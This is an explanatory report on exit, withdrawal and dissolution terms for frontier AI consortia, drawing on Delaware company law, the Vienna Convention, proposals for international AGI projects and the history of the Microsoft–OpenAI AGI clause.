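# Exit and Dissolution Clauses for Frontier AI Consortia

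## What is an exit clause, and what would an AI consortium have to divide?

An exit clause is a term in an agreement between partners that settles in advance how one of them may leave, what it may take and what it will still owe. A dissolution clause does the same for the end of the whole venture. Companies that run a business together write such clauses, as do states that share a laboratory or satellite network. The clauses now matter for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, because governments and firms have begun to form consortia to build it. In this report, a consortium is any arrangement in which several firms or states jointly own or control an asset or a decision, whatever its legal form.

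On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched one such consortium, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission and private partners. EFAI is a non-profit research lab. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it starts with more than €1 billion. Private founders, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so the founders have a few months before then to agree on terms for exit and dissolution.

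Lawyers use a small vocabulary for parting. Four friends who own a sailing boat together are enough to illustrate it.

- *Deadlock*: the members cannot reach the vote that their agreement requires for a decision they have to make. The engine has failed, a repair needs three votes, and the friends split two against two.
- *Withdrawal*: one member leaves and the consortium continues. One friend moves inland and the other three keep sailing. The time between announcing a withdrawal and the moment it takes effect is the notice period.
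- *Expulsion*: the other members make one leave against its will. A friend has not paid the harbour fees for two years, and the rest vote him out.
- *Buyout*: one or more members pay another for its share. The three who stay give the fourth a quarter of what the boat is worth.
- *Dissolution*: the consortium itself ends and the members divide its assets and debts. The friends sell the boat, pay the boatyard and share what remains.
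- *Sunset clause*: a clause that ends an agreement or a right on a fixed date or event unless the members renew it. The friends agreed on five summers, and after the fifth they must sign again or stop.
- *Surviving obligation*: a duty that still binds a member after it has left. The friend who moved inland still owes a quarter of last season's repair bill.

### Three legal forms

What a member can take away depends first on what it belongs to.

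The loosest form is a contract between firms. It creates no new legal entity, so each firm keeps the chips and files it already owned, and leaving means ending the contract. But unless the firms agreed at the outset who owns what they made together and who may keep using it, they will have to negotiate this as they separate, when relations between them are worst.

A joint venture is a business that two or more otherwise separate firms own. It more often takes the form of a company that they set up for the purpose. The company then owns the machines and the model, and the members own shares in the company. A member that leaves sells its shares, and it gets no right to the machines or the model unless the members have agreed to one.

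States can also found an organisation by treaty. It can own property much as a company can, but its members are governments, which normally cannot sell their membership. A state can leave by giving notice if the treaty provides for that. Enforcement is also weaker, because an international court can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted the court's authority.

EFAI's founders have chosen something in between, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which is a body under EU law whose members are mainly states. When the European Union set up an EDIC for digital commons, it gave that body legal personality and the power to own and dispose of property, including intellectual property, to sign contracts, and to go to court. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022), the legal basis for all EDICs, has an article on winding up. The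 European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1432* (2024), which founded an EDIC for blockchain services, lists articles on duration and winding up among the essential elements of its statutes. EFAI's founders will probably have to write something similar, though it could be short. For BBMRI-ERIC, a European research body that links collections of biological samples, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22 November 2013* (2013) lets the assembly of members vote to terminate it. A rule of that kind settles who can end the venture but not how to divide its assets, which is the harder question for a frontier model.

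### Proposals for shared frontier AI

Several authors have outlined larger consortia than EFAI, and they have thought much more about how members would join than how they would leave.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a treaty organisation modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other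 eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members, including companies, though companies would get no vote. The organisation would own the models, and its computing power would be split equally between the US and other founding countries. Members would also promise not to train very large models outside the project without its approval.

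Votes follow equity, so the US could settle ordinary questions alone. For major decisions, such as what values to train into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, MacAskill's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in his appendix has only the first condition. Without the second, the US could make every major decision alone if companies bought the whole 23% and the threshold counted only voting equity, because it would then hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%.

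The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or dissolution. It is an interim arrangement, and definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The treaty leaves open what would apply if the members failed to agree by then. The lack of a withdrawal clause is a little odd, because MacAskill explicitly worries about the US breaking away with the project. To guard against this, he proposes keeping model weights only in encrypted parts and giving the other founders switches that could shut down data centres, but he offers no procedure for a member that wants to leave peacefully.

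In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of states outside the two leading AI powers. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and argue that mid-sized states can reach the frontier only if they pool chips, researchers and data. They leave open the partnership's legal form and the rights to the finished models. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, have a central body run them for everyone or publish them. Licensing rights might be equal or depend on what each state had contributed. The blueprint includes no terms for exit.

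Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range from chips to applications, and should not try to be self-sufficient. If so, a partnership among them is more likely than most to need an exit clause, because a member that sees the shared model fall behind has reason to spend its money elsewhere.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers a company to a treaty. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, could buy shares, perhaps capped at 20% per country. Depending on its class, a share could carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Bostrom prefers this model mainly because property law already exists and has held up under a lot of strain, while a governance scheme invented for AGI would be untested.

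That choice makes ordinary withdrawal almost trivial, because a shareholder who wants to leave can sell. This is enough for a pension fund, but it is much less useful to a government that joined to secure access to the technology, since selling its shares brings in money without providing that access. The state where the company is based could also nationalise it or force foreign shareholders to sell, which would amount to expelling them. Bostrom therefore wants the host government to promise to do neither. He adds that if the host broke this promise, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their own territory.

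### The example consortium

An invented consortium helps show what an exit clause does. It has four members, which may be firms or states. A holds 52% and is both host and operator, so the main data centre is on its territory and its staff run the training. B, C and D hold 16% each. A's 52% is the share MacAskill gives the US, and the voting rules can also follow his.

A's 52% always wins on ordinary questions, so there can be no deadlock and B, C and D have no real say. Major decisions require two-thirds, so A needs one ally, whose 16% brings the total to 68%. The three small members can block A on these decisions only by voting together, because any two of them have 32%, just short of the third they would need. Even together, with 48%, they cannot pass anything that A opposes.

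MacAskill's second condition requires the support of two-thirds of the members, which means three of the four. A now needs two allies, and any two of the small members can block a decision. This protects B, C and D better but also makes deadlock more likely. If A and B vote against C and D, the first rule alone would settle the matter in A's favour with 68% of the votes, but with the second condition neither side has enough members to win.

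### What there is to divide

Suppose that B wants to leave. If the consortium owned a boat, B would get 16% of its price, but the consortium's actual assets are harder to divide.

Most of the value lies in the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy can run the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a plain-language companion to the Oxford blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. The comparison also applies when a member leaves. B would have no use for 16% of the pages, but it could take a complete copy, just as good as the original, while A, C and D kept theirs. A, C and D would then no longer be the only ones with the model, so they could not charge as much for it. They would also have no say over what B did with its copy, including whether B removed the safeguards.

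The other members also cannot count on getting the weights back. B can return one set of disks and erase another in front of witnesses, but nobody can be certain that there was no third. The members can easily check that B has returned a building, but they have to trust that it has kept no copy of a file, unless they arranged from the start that B would never hold a complete one. The same problem applies to what B's engineers learned. Frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets and much less on patents, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and a training method in an engineer's memory leaves no public record of who owns it, as a patent would.

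Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, poses the opposite problem because nobody can copy it and it is hard to move. In the example, it is on A's land, uses A's electricity and falls under A's law. The 48% that B, C and D own is therefore in practice a claim against A, and its value depends on whether A is willing to pay or a court can make it. The position is different when each member contributes machines in its own country. EFAI's 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running day and night, and the Élysée release describes them as access to public computing infrastructure. A country that left could keep its machines and stop granting access, and the lab would lose computing time it had planned to use for training.

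Compute also becomes outdated while people argue about it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. They warn that the underlying estimates are unreliable, and the figures track what leaders spend, not how fast chips wear out, but they give a sense of the pace. A cluster that cost as much as the world's largest when B gave notice would have cost about half as much as the new leader after a one-year notice period, and 28% as much after a two-year lawsuit. It might still run as well as on its first day but no longer be enough to train a competitive model, which was the reason for owning it.

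The consortium also makes decisions about safety, such as whether to deploy the model, publish its weights, or halt a training run that has produced something alarming. These decisions are assets of a sort, since members pay to have a say in them, but members cannot divide them. B, for example, cannot publish only its 16% of a model. As long as the members share one model, each decision applies to all of them, including those who voted against it.

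Giving each of the four members a copy of the weights would divide them fairly, but it would end the members' joint control over release. Each member could then decide alone whether to publish, so one careless member could make the weights public even if the other three were cautious, and nobody could undo it.

The host may have power over the consortium that does not come from shares. In Bostrom's model, the host government can forbid the company to deploy a product and can stop the development of more advanced models until they meet its safety standards. If A is a state, it has the same power over the example consortium. Even if B, C and D had every vote the agreement requires, including that of A's own delegate, A's regulator could still close the data centre.

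## What happens if the founding agreement says nothing about leaving?

If the founding agreement says nothing about leaving, the default rules of company law or treaty law apply. Under company law, firms mostly end up before a judge, who may order the business sold or closed. Treaty law mostly makes it hard for states to leave at all.

Delaware is the obvious place to start for firms because many large American companies register there and its Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, has decided many cases between co-owners.

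### Companies with two equal owners

Section 273 of Delaware's corporation law covers a joint venture corporation with two stockholders who each own 50%. If they cannot agree whether to end the venture and dispose of its assets, either one may ask the court to end it. Neither has to show the other did anything wrong, so Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Grants Dissolution of 50 50 Joint Venture* (2018) calls the procedure a no-fault business divorce. The owner who petitions proposes a plan for dividing the assets. The owners then have three months to agree on that plan or another one, and a year from the petition to carry it out. If they miss either deadline, the court may dissolve the company and appoint a receiver, an outsider who winds up its affairs.

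Dissolution under section 273 is not automatic. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Explains Nuances of § 273 Dissolution Requirements* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the court refused to dissolve two joint venture corporations, telling the petitioners that they had "more work to do". The business also does not have to close. Fox Rothschild's *Joint Venture Dissolution Under Section 273 Appropriate Remedies* describes a 2002 case, *Fulk*, in which the court approved a plan to sell the venture intact to either of its two owners. Founders can also opt out of section 273 in the company's charter or in a written agreement.

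Section 273 does not apply if the company has a third stockholder, even one with a single share. Section 226 has no such limit. It lets the court appoint a custodian, a temporary outside manager, in two kinds of deadlock. In the first, the stockholders are too divided to elect new directors. In the second, the directors are too divided to act, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable harm. The custodian normally keeps the company running, but the court can order something else.

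It did so with TransPerfect, a translation company that Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe had founded in 1992. Elting owned 50%, Shawe 49% and Shawe's mother 1%. The founders were the only directors, and they fought over hiring, acquisitions and how much profit to pay out. The business made money throughout. Elting went to court in 2014, and in 2015 the judge concluded that the feud threatened the business and ordered a custodian to sell the company. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. One of its five justices dissented, arguing that section 226 did not let a court force the owners of a solvent company to sell their shares. Shawe won the auction, paid Elting $385 million for her half, and took control in 2018.

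This process worked tolerably well for a translation company, which kept its customers, and Elting got a market price, but it took four years. If cluster costs grew for that long at the rate Abecassis and colleagues project, a cluster that matched the leader at the start would have cost about 8% as much as the leading cluster at the end. An auction also means showing the business to bidders, some of whom are competitors. TransPerfect later sued a losing bidder, alleging that it had misused confidential information from the sale, which the bidder denied. The seller of a frontier model would have more to lose, because the things bidders most want to inspect are also the easiest to copy.

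Neither section would help the example consortium much. Section 273 does not apply because the consortium has four members. A can normally elect every director with its 52%, so a custodian would rarely have a divided board to deal with.

### Limited liability companies

Many joint ventures are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose members can arrange almost everything by contract. Under Delaware law, a member may not resign before the company ends unless the LLC agreement allows it. If a member drops out anyway, for instance through bankruptcy, the company by default continues without it.

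That leaves section 18-802, which lets a member ask the court to dissolve the LLC when it is "not reasonably practicable to carry on the business" in line with the LLC agreement. Judges have discretion over whether to order dissolution and do so sparingly, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Insider*, though deadlock among the members has been enough in several cases.

One dissolution case concerned Genitrix, a small biotechnology company. Its members could dissolve it with 75% of the votes, but they were too divided to reach that share on anything. Potter Anderson's *Fisk Ventures, LLC v. Andrews Segal and Genitrix, LLC* recounts the judge's reasoning that a court decree was therefore the only remaining way out. Genitrix had also run out of money, which made the case easier. It would be harder to show that a consortium could not carry on if it was still training models and selling access to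 them.

An LLC can also fail because it never had the rights its business depended on. In 2016 MirTech and Decco set up an LLC to sell products based on a chemical that keeps fruit fresh, and MirTech licensed its patents and know-how to it. A third company disputed MirTech's ownership, and in a 2017 settlement MirTech conceded that the rights belonged to that company. Decco then sought dissolution and won, according to the opinion published by Delaware Courts. The same could happen to an AI consortium if A contributed training code that turned out to belong to someone else.

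An exit clause does not always keep members out of court. In *Haley v. Talcott* (2004), the agreement let one of two equal owners sell his share to the other at a fair price. But he had personally guaranteed the company's mortgage, and the clause would not have released him from that guarantee. The judge considered the clause inadequate for that reason and ordered dissolution.

These rules protect owners who are stuck, but they do much less for a minority that the majority treats badly. Other jurisdictions give more weight to such mistreatment. Moll (2018) catalogued the grounds for dissolving an LLC in every US jurisdiction and counts oppressive conduct among them. In England, shareholders can complain that those in control have run the company in a way that is unfairly prejudicial to them, and the usual remedy is an order that those in control buy their shares. A buyout would suit B, C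 and D better than dissolution because they would get money without having to prove that the whole venture had broken down, though they would still need to prove unfairness. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let a shareholder demand a buyout merely because trust between the owners had gone.

### A model that the members own jointly

If the members have a contract but no company to hold the model, they may own it jointly. In that case, intellectual property law supplies the default rules, which in the United States differ for patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

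Each co-owner of a patent may use the invention, sell products based on it and license it to outsiders without the other owners' consent and without sharing the money with them. Co-owners must normally all join a lawsuit against an infringer, so any one of them can also protect an outsider by refusing to join. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a company being sued over a surgical instrument found a technician who had helped invent it but was not named on the patent. He had contributed to two of the patent's 55 claims, which made him a co-owner of the whole patent. He sold the company a licence, and the court dismissed the lawsuit.

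Each co-owner of a copyright may likewise use the work and grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, but must share the profits with them. Suppose that D licensed the consortium's model to an outsider and made $100 million. D would keep all of it under the patent rule, but under the copyright rule it would owe A, B and C $84 million if the members' shares in the copyright matched their shares in the consortium. Without an agreement on shares, joint authors normally own equal parts, and D would owe $75 million.

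Trade secret law has no comparable rule for co-owners. The main American statutes protect the owner of a secret against people who obtain it improperly or break a duty to keep it. D would have obtained the model lawfully, so a court would have to decide from the contract and the members' dealings whether D had promised to keep it secret, and from whom. If D published the weights, the others might win damages, but the weights would no longer be a trade secret.

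It is uncertain which of these rules applies to model weights. A patent can protect a training method, but probably not the numbers it produces. American copyright requires a human author. A developer can argue that its engineers shaped the weights by choosing the data and design, but an opponent can answer that an automatic process set every number. Trade secret law fits unpublished weights best, since they are valuable because others do not have them, but it is also where co-owners have the least guidance. A consortium that relies on joint ownership without further terms could easily spend its first year in court arguing over which law applies.

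### Treaties without an exit clause

For states, the default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. Courts still treat many of its rules as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the convention.

The basic rule is in Article 54, quoted in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A state may withdraw "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty" or at any time if all the parties consent. Without a withdrawal clause, any other member can therefore block a withdrawal. A clause does not prevent every dispute, as the disagreement over whether North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows.

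Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no clause on ending or leaving, such as the UN Charter. A state cannot withdraw from one unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In practice, a determined state can stop participating. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations and came back in September 1966. The UN treated the absence as a pause in cooperation and let Indonesia resume its seat.

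The best-known test of these rules involved a shared technical project. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. The treaty had no exit clause. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. In its 1997 ruling, the International Court of Justice found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, and it examined each of Hungary's other arguments.

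Hungary relied partly on the rule on serious breaches, now in Article 60. When one state breaks a provision that is essential to a treaty's purpose, all the others can together suspend or end the treaty, either with that state alone or for everyone. A state acting alone can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender if the breach specially affects it. It can suspend its own obligations altogether if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. Czechoslovakia had built a replacement dam and diverted the river, and the Court agreed that the diversion was a breach. But the diversion came in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice, so Hungary had acted too early.

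This article gives B, C and D a power that their votes do not. If A cut them off from the model, and access to it was essential to the treaty, the three could end the treaty by agreeing unanimously among themselves, without A's consent. A secret training run outside the project might also count as a breach that changes every party's position, and D could then suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement.

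Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The Court rejected these arguments, partly because the parties could have expected environmental knowledge to advance. Finke thinks Article 62 might apply to a treaty limiting AI if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That would matter to the members, but it is hard to call unforeseen, because states that sign a treaty about frontier AI in 2026 know that the technology moves fast and that outsiders may catch up.

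Under Article 70, when a treaty ends or a state leaves, future duties stop but existing rights and obligations continue, so a departing member still owes last year's contribution. The article has no formula for dividing a laboratory, a cluster or a model, so the members would have to negotiate one after they had fallen out. The Court's judgment left Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the 1977 treaty, in a similar position. The Court held that the treaty was still in force and told them to negotiate over what to do with the dams.

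### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

The largest new AI body founded by treaty, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), does have a withdrawal clause. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation for cooperation on AI and its governance. Its members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

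Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement soon after it was signed. Under Article 17, a state withdraws by giving written notice that names a date at least one year ahead. Leaving does not cancel its existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions to the budget. The clause thus gives members an express right to withdraw, with the same twelve-month minimum notice as Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, so a member need not show that the treaty implies one.

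For now, leaving is even easier for a country that has signed the agreement but not ratified it. It can change its mind without giving a year's notice, because the agreement does not yet bind it as a member. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

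Magliveras worries about what happens if few others follow. WAICO's council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the quorum is two-thirds of all members. With only three members, two could hold a meeting, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. Two-thirds of two voters means both of them, so this would happen only if one abstained. But Magliveras still seems right to worry that members of a body that small might soon consider leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, even if one did leave, the treaty would not lapse merely because fewer than three parties remained, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

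A notice period and a rule on old debts are probably enough for a body that mainly trains people, matches suppliers with users and coordinates standards. But WAICO may also run cooperative projects that earn revenue. If one of those produced a valuable model, Article 17 as Magliveras describes it would determine when a member could leave, but not whether the member could take a copy.

### The day D wants to leave

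Suppose the example consortium is a Delaware LLC with the voting rules from the previous section and no exit clause, and D's directors decide that D should leave.

D cannot resign. It can sell its right to 16% of the profits, but the buyer gets no vote unless all the other members agree to admit the buyer as a member. By default, members with rights to more than two-thirds of the profits can dissolve an LLC. If profits are split in proportion to ownership, D cannot reach that threshold without A. A has little reason to support dissolution as long as it runs the data centre and wins every ordinary vote.

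So D could go to court under section 18-802. If A is outvoting D, there is no deadlock and D will probably lose. D's chances are better if the members are deadlocked on a decision the business cannot do without. Say A and B want to deploy a new model, C and D refuse, and the agreement requires three of the four members to approve. Even then, a judge might hesitate to close a company whose older model was earning money.

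Even if D won, A could wind up the company if no manager did, unless D persuaded the court to appoint somebody else. The default rule in Counsel Stack's *§ 18-803 — Winding up* (2026) gives this power to members with more than half of the profits. The company would pay its creditors first, and D would receive its share of what was left. By default, a member cannot demand payment in anything but cash, so D could not insist on a copy of the weights.

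Suppose the consortium is a treaty body whose members are four states, A, B, C and D, and D wants to leave. D can ask the others for their consent, which any of them can refuse. It can also claim that the treaty implies a right to withdraw and give twelve months' notice, though the others may dispute that claim. If A has broken an essential promise, D may be able to suspend its part of the treaty, but it normally has to notify the others and allow three months for objections. In the meantime, D still owes its contributions. When it leaves, it has no automatic claim to a refund, a share of the chips or the model.

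D could also recall its engineers and stop paying, whether or not it had a legal right to leave. The others could protest and cut off its access to the model, but they could sue only if D had accepted a court's jurisdiction. For a small member, the result would be roughly the same as a lawful exit, but with more ill will.

If state A, which hosts the data centre, walked out of the treaty body, it would be better placed than B, C and D to continue the project. The data centre would still be on its territory, and the staff there would still know how to run the model. The other three states could have the stronger legal case, and might even be able to end the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but they would have no computing power to continue with.

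## What happened when frontier AI partners disagreed?

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in advance that Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. They weakened that condition in October 2025 and apparently dropped it in April 2026. The companies behind Stargate, a plan for data centres in the United States, announced a joint company before they had finished agreeing on how it would work. A year later, they were reportedly making separate contracts instead.

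### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI never set up a joint venture. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and separately holds a licence to its technology, so the licence determines what Microsoft may use, regardless of how many shares it has.

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing power, but it thought that building a product to earn some would change its focus. It decided instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" while keeping AGI, and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the licensed technologies.

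The 36-page contract behind this announcement became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The partners could disagree about how much work is "most", which humans to compare the system with, and whether a system is highly autonomous if a person still checks its output. OpenAI's 2019 announcement instead described AGI as a system that masters more fields of study than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A system could meet that description and still fail the contract's test, because a lot of paid work is physical.

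OpenAI gave its own nonprofit board the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes these provisions from a 2023 page on OpenAI's structure.

The two companies reportedly also tried a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 article in The Information, a technology news site, which relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the article, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than human abilities, but the companies could still disagree before the profits arrived, because the test was whether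 the systems were *able* to earn that much. The test also had little to do with the original definition, since a popular product might earn $100 billion without being able to do most human work.

### The case for the old clause

The clause was meant to serve the mission in OpenAI's charter, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, though it looks odd as a commercial term. From 2019, a nonprofit controlled the company that took investors' money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends that structure, emphasises the nonprofit's legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests above those of investors. A licence that excluded AGI was consistent with this duty. Microsoft could earn a return on ordinary products, while the board would keep control of a system that could do most human work. Without the clause, one investor might have obtained the most powerful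 technology in the world under a contract signed when OpenAI was a small lab.

The clause also tied Microsoft's loss of access to the arrival of AGI rather than to a fixed date. In 2019 nobody knew whether AGI was five years away or fifty. A licence with a fixed end date might have expired long before AGI, when there was no need to cut Microsoft off, or long after it, when it was too late to prevent harm.

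In practice, this protection depended on the board's willingness to use it. By October 2025, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Declaring AGI would have cut off one of OpenAI's most important backers and probably led to a lawsuit over the definition, so the clause would have been hardest to use when it was most needed.

### Why the trigger invited renegotiation

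Even an unused trigger affects how partners deal with each other. Fortune reports that people saw OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

Suppose that B in the example consortium has a six-year licence to the shared model and expects to earn $1 billion a year from it, but A can end the licence by declaring that the model has become AGI. B thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that A will do so before that year's money comes in. B can then expect $0.8 billion in the first year, $0.64 billion in the second, and about $2.95 billion over all six, instead of $6 billion.

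If A does not intend to make the declaration, the right to make it is worth little to A, but B should be willing to pay up to about $3 billion to remove it. Both gain if A sells the right for a price in between. If A refuses to sell at any reasonable price, B learns that A may be planning to use it and will start looking for another supplier. Either way, B has a reason to reopen the contract, and that reason gets stronger as the model improves, because the licence becomes more valuable and the declaration more likely.

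If people could measure AGI, B could at least follow the model's progress and plan for the end of its licence. But neither company's chief executive had much faith in the concept. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had earlier been dismissive of companies that credit themselves with reaching it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist also said that they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. A lab can adjust its own research goal without taking away anyone's rights, but doing the same with a contract term would let one side decide after the fact what the other had agreed to.

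### October 2025: a panel to verify the declaration

OpenAI and Microsoft first signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft announced while they were still working on the final contract. That contract followed on 28 October 2025, together with a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This resembles expert determination, in which a named expert rather than a judge settles a technical question.

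Under the new contract, Microsoft also stood to lose much less from a declaration of AGI. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, because the contract did not count these as research.

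If the panel verified OpenAI's declaration of AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive licence, its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. These changes would benefit OpenAI, so it still had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The published process began with a declaration by OpenAI, so Microsoft apparently could not ask the panel for an opinion before then.

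The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not agree on a definition or a timeline. A panel can stop one side from judging its own case, but it also needs a question it can answer. Engineers inspecting a bridge will usually agree on whether it can carry forty tonnes, but experts deciding whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work must first invent a test, which the losing side will then attack.

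The same contract also set a compute limit, which was much easier to check. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said these thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. Engineers can count the computing operations in a training run, so a dispute about a threshold would mostly be about records. But such a limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

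### April 2026: fixed dates

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that its cloud business would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, and that their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026).

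Two months later, on 27 April, they changed the exclusive licence, the role of AGI and the limits on selling through other clouds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the changes to Microsoft's concern that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon might violate their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms personally. Microsoft had objected to the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft.

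If that account is right, the April dispute was about exclusivity, and the partners dropped the AGI trigger along with the rest of the old terms. The October renegotiation is therefore better evidence that the trigger itself caused trouble. By April there was also less reason to keep the trigger, because an AGI declaration could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights once they were gone.

Microsoft announced that, under the new terms, OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and he is probably right. But the announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods, so it is unclear when Microsoft's rights to those methods now end.

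| | Original arrangement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | AGI has no role in the published terms |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until AGI | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate published term | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No published term |
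| Exclusivity | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Exclusive licence until AGI | Non-exclusive licence; OpenAI can sell through any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Commercial terms do not cover AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

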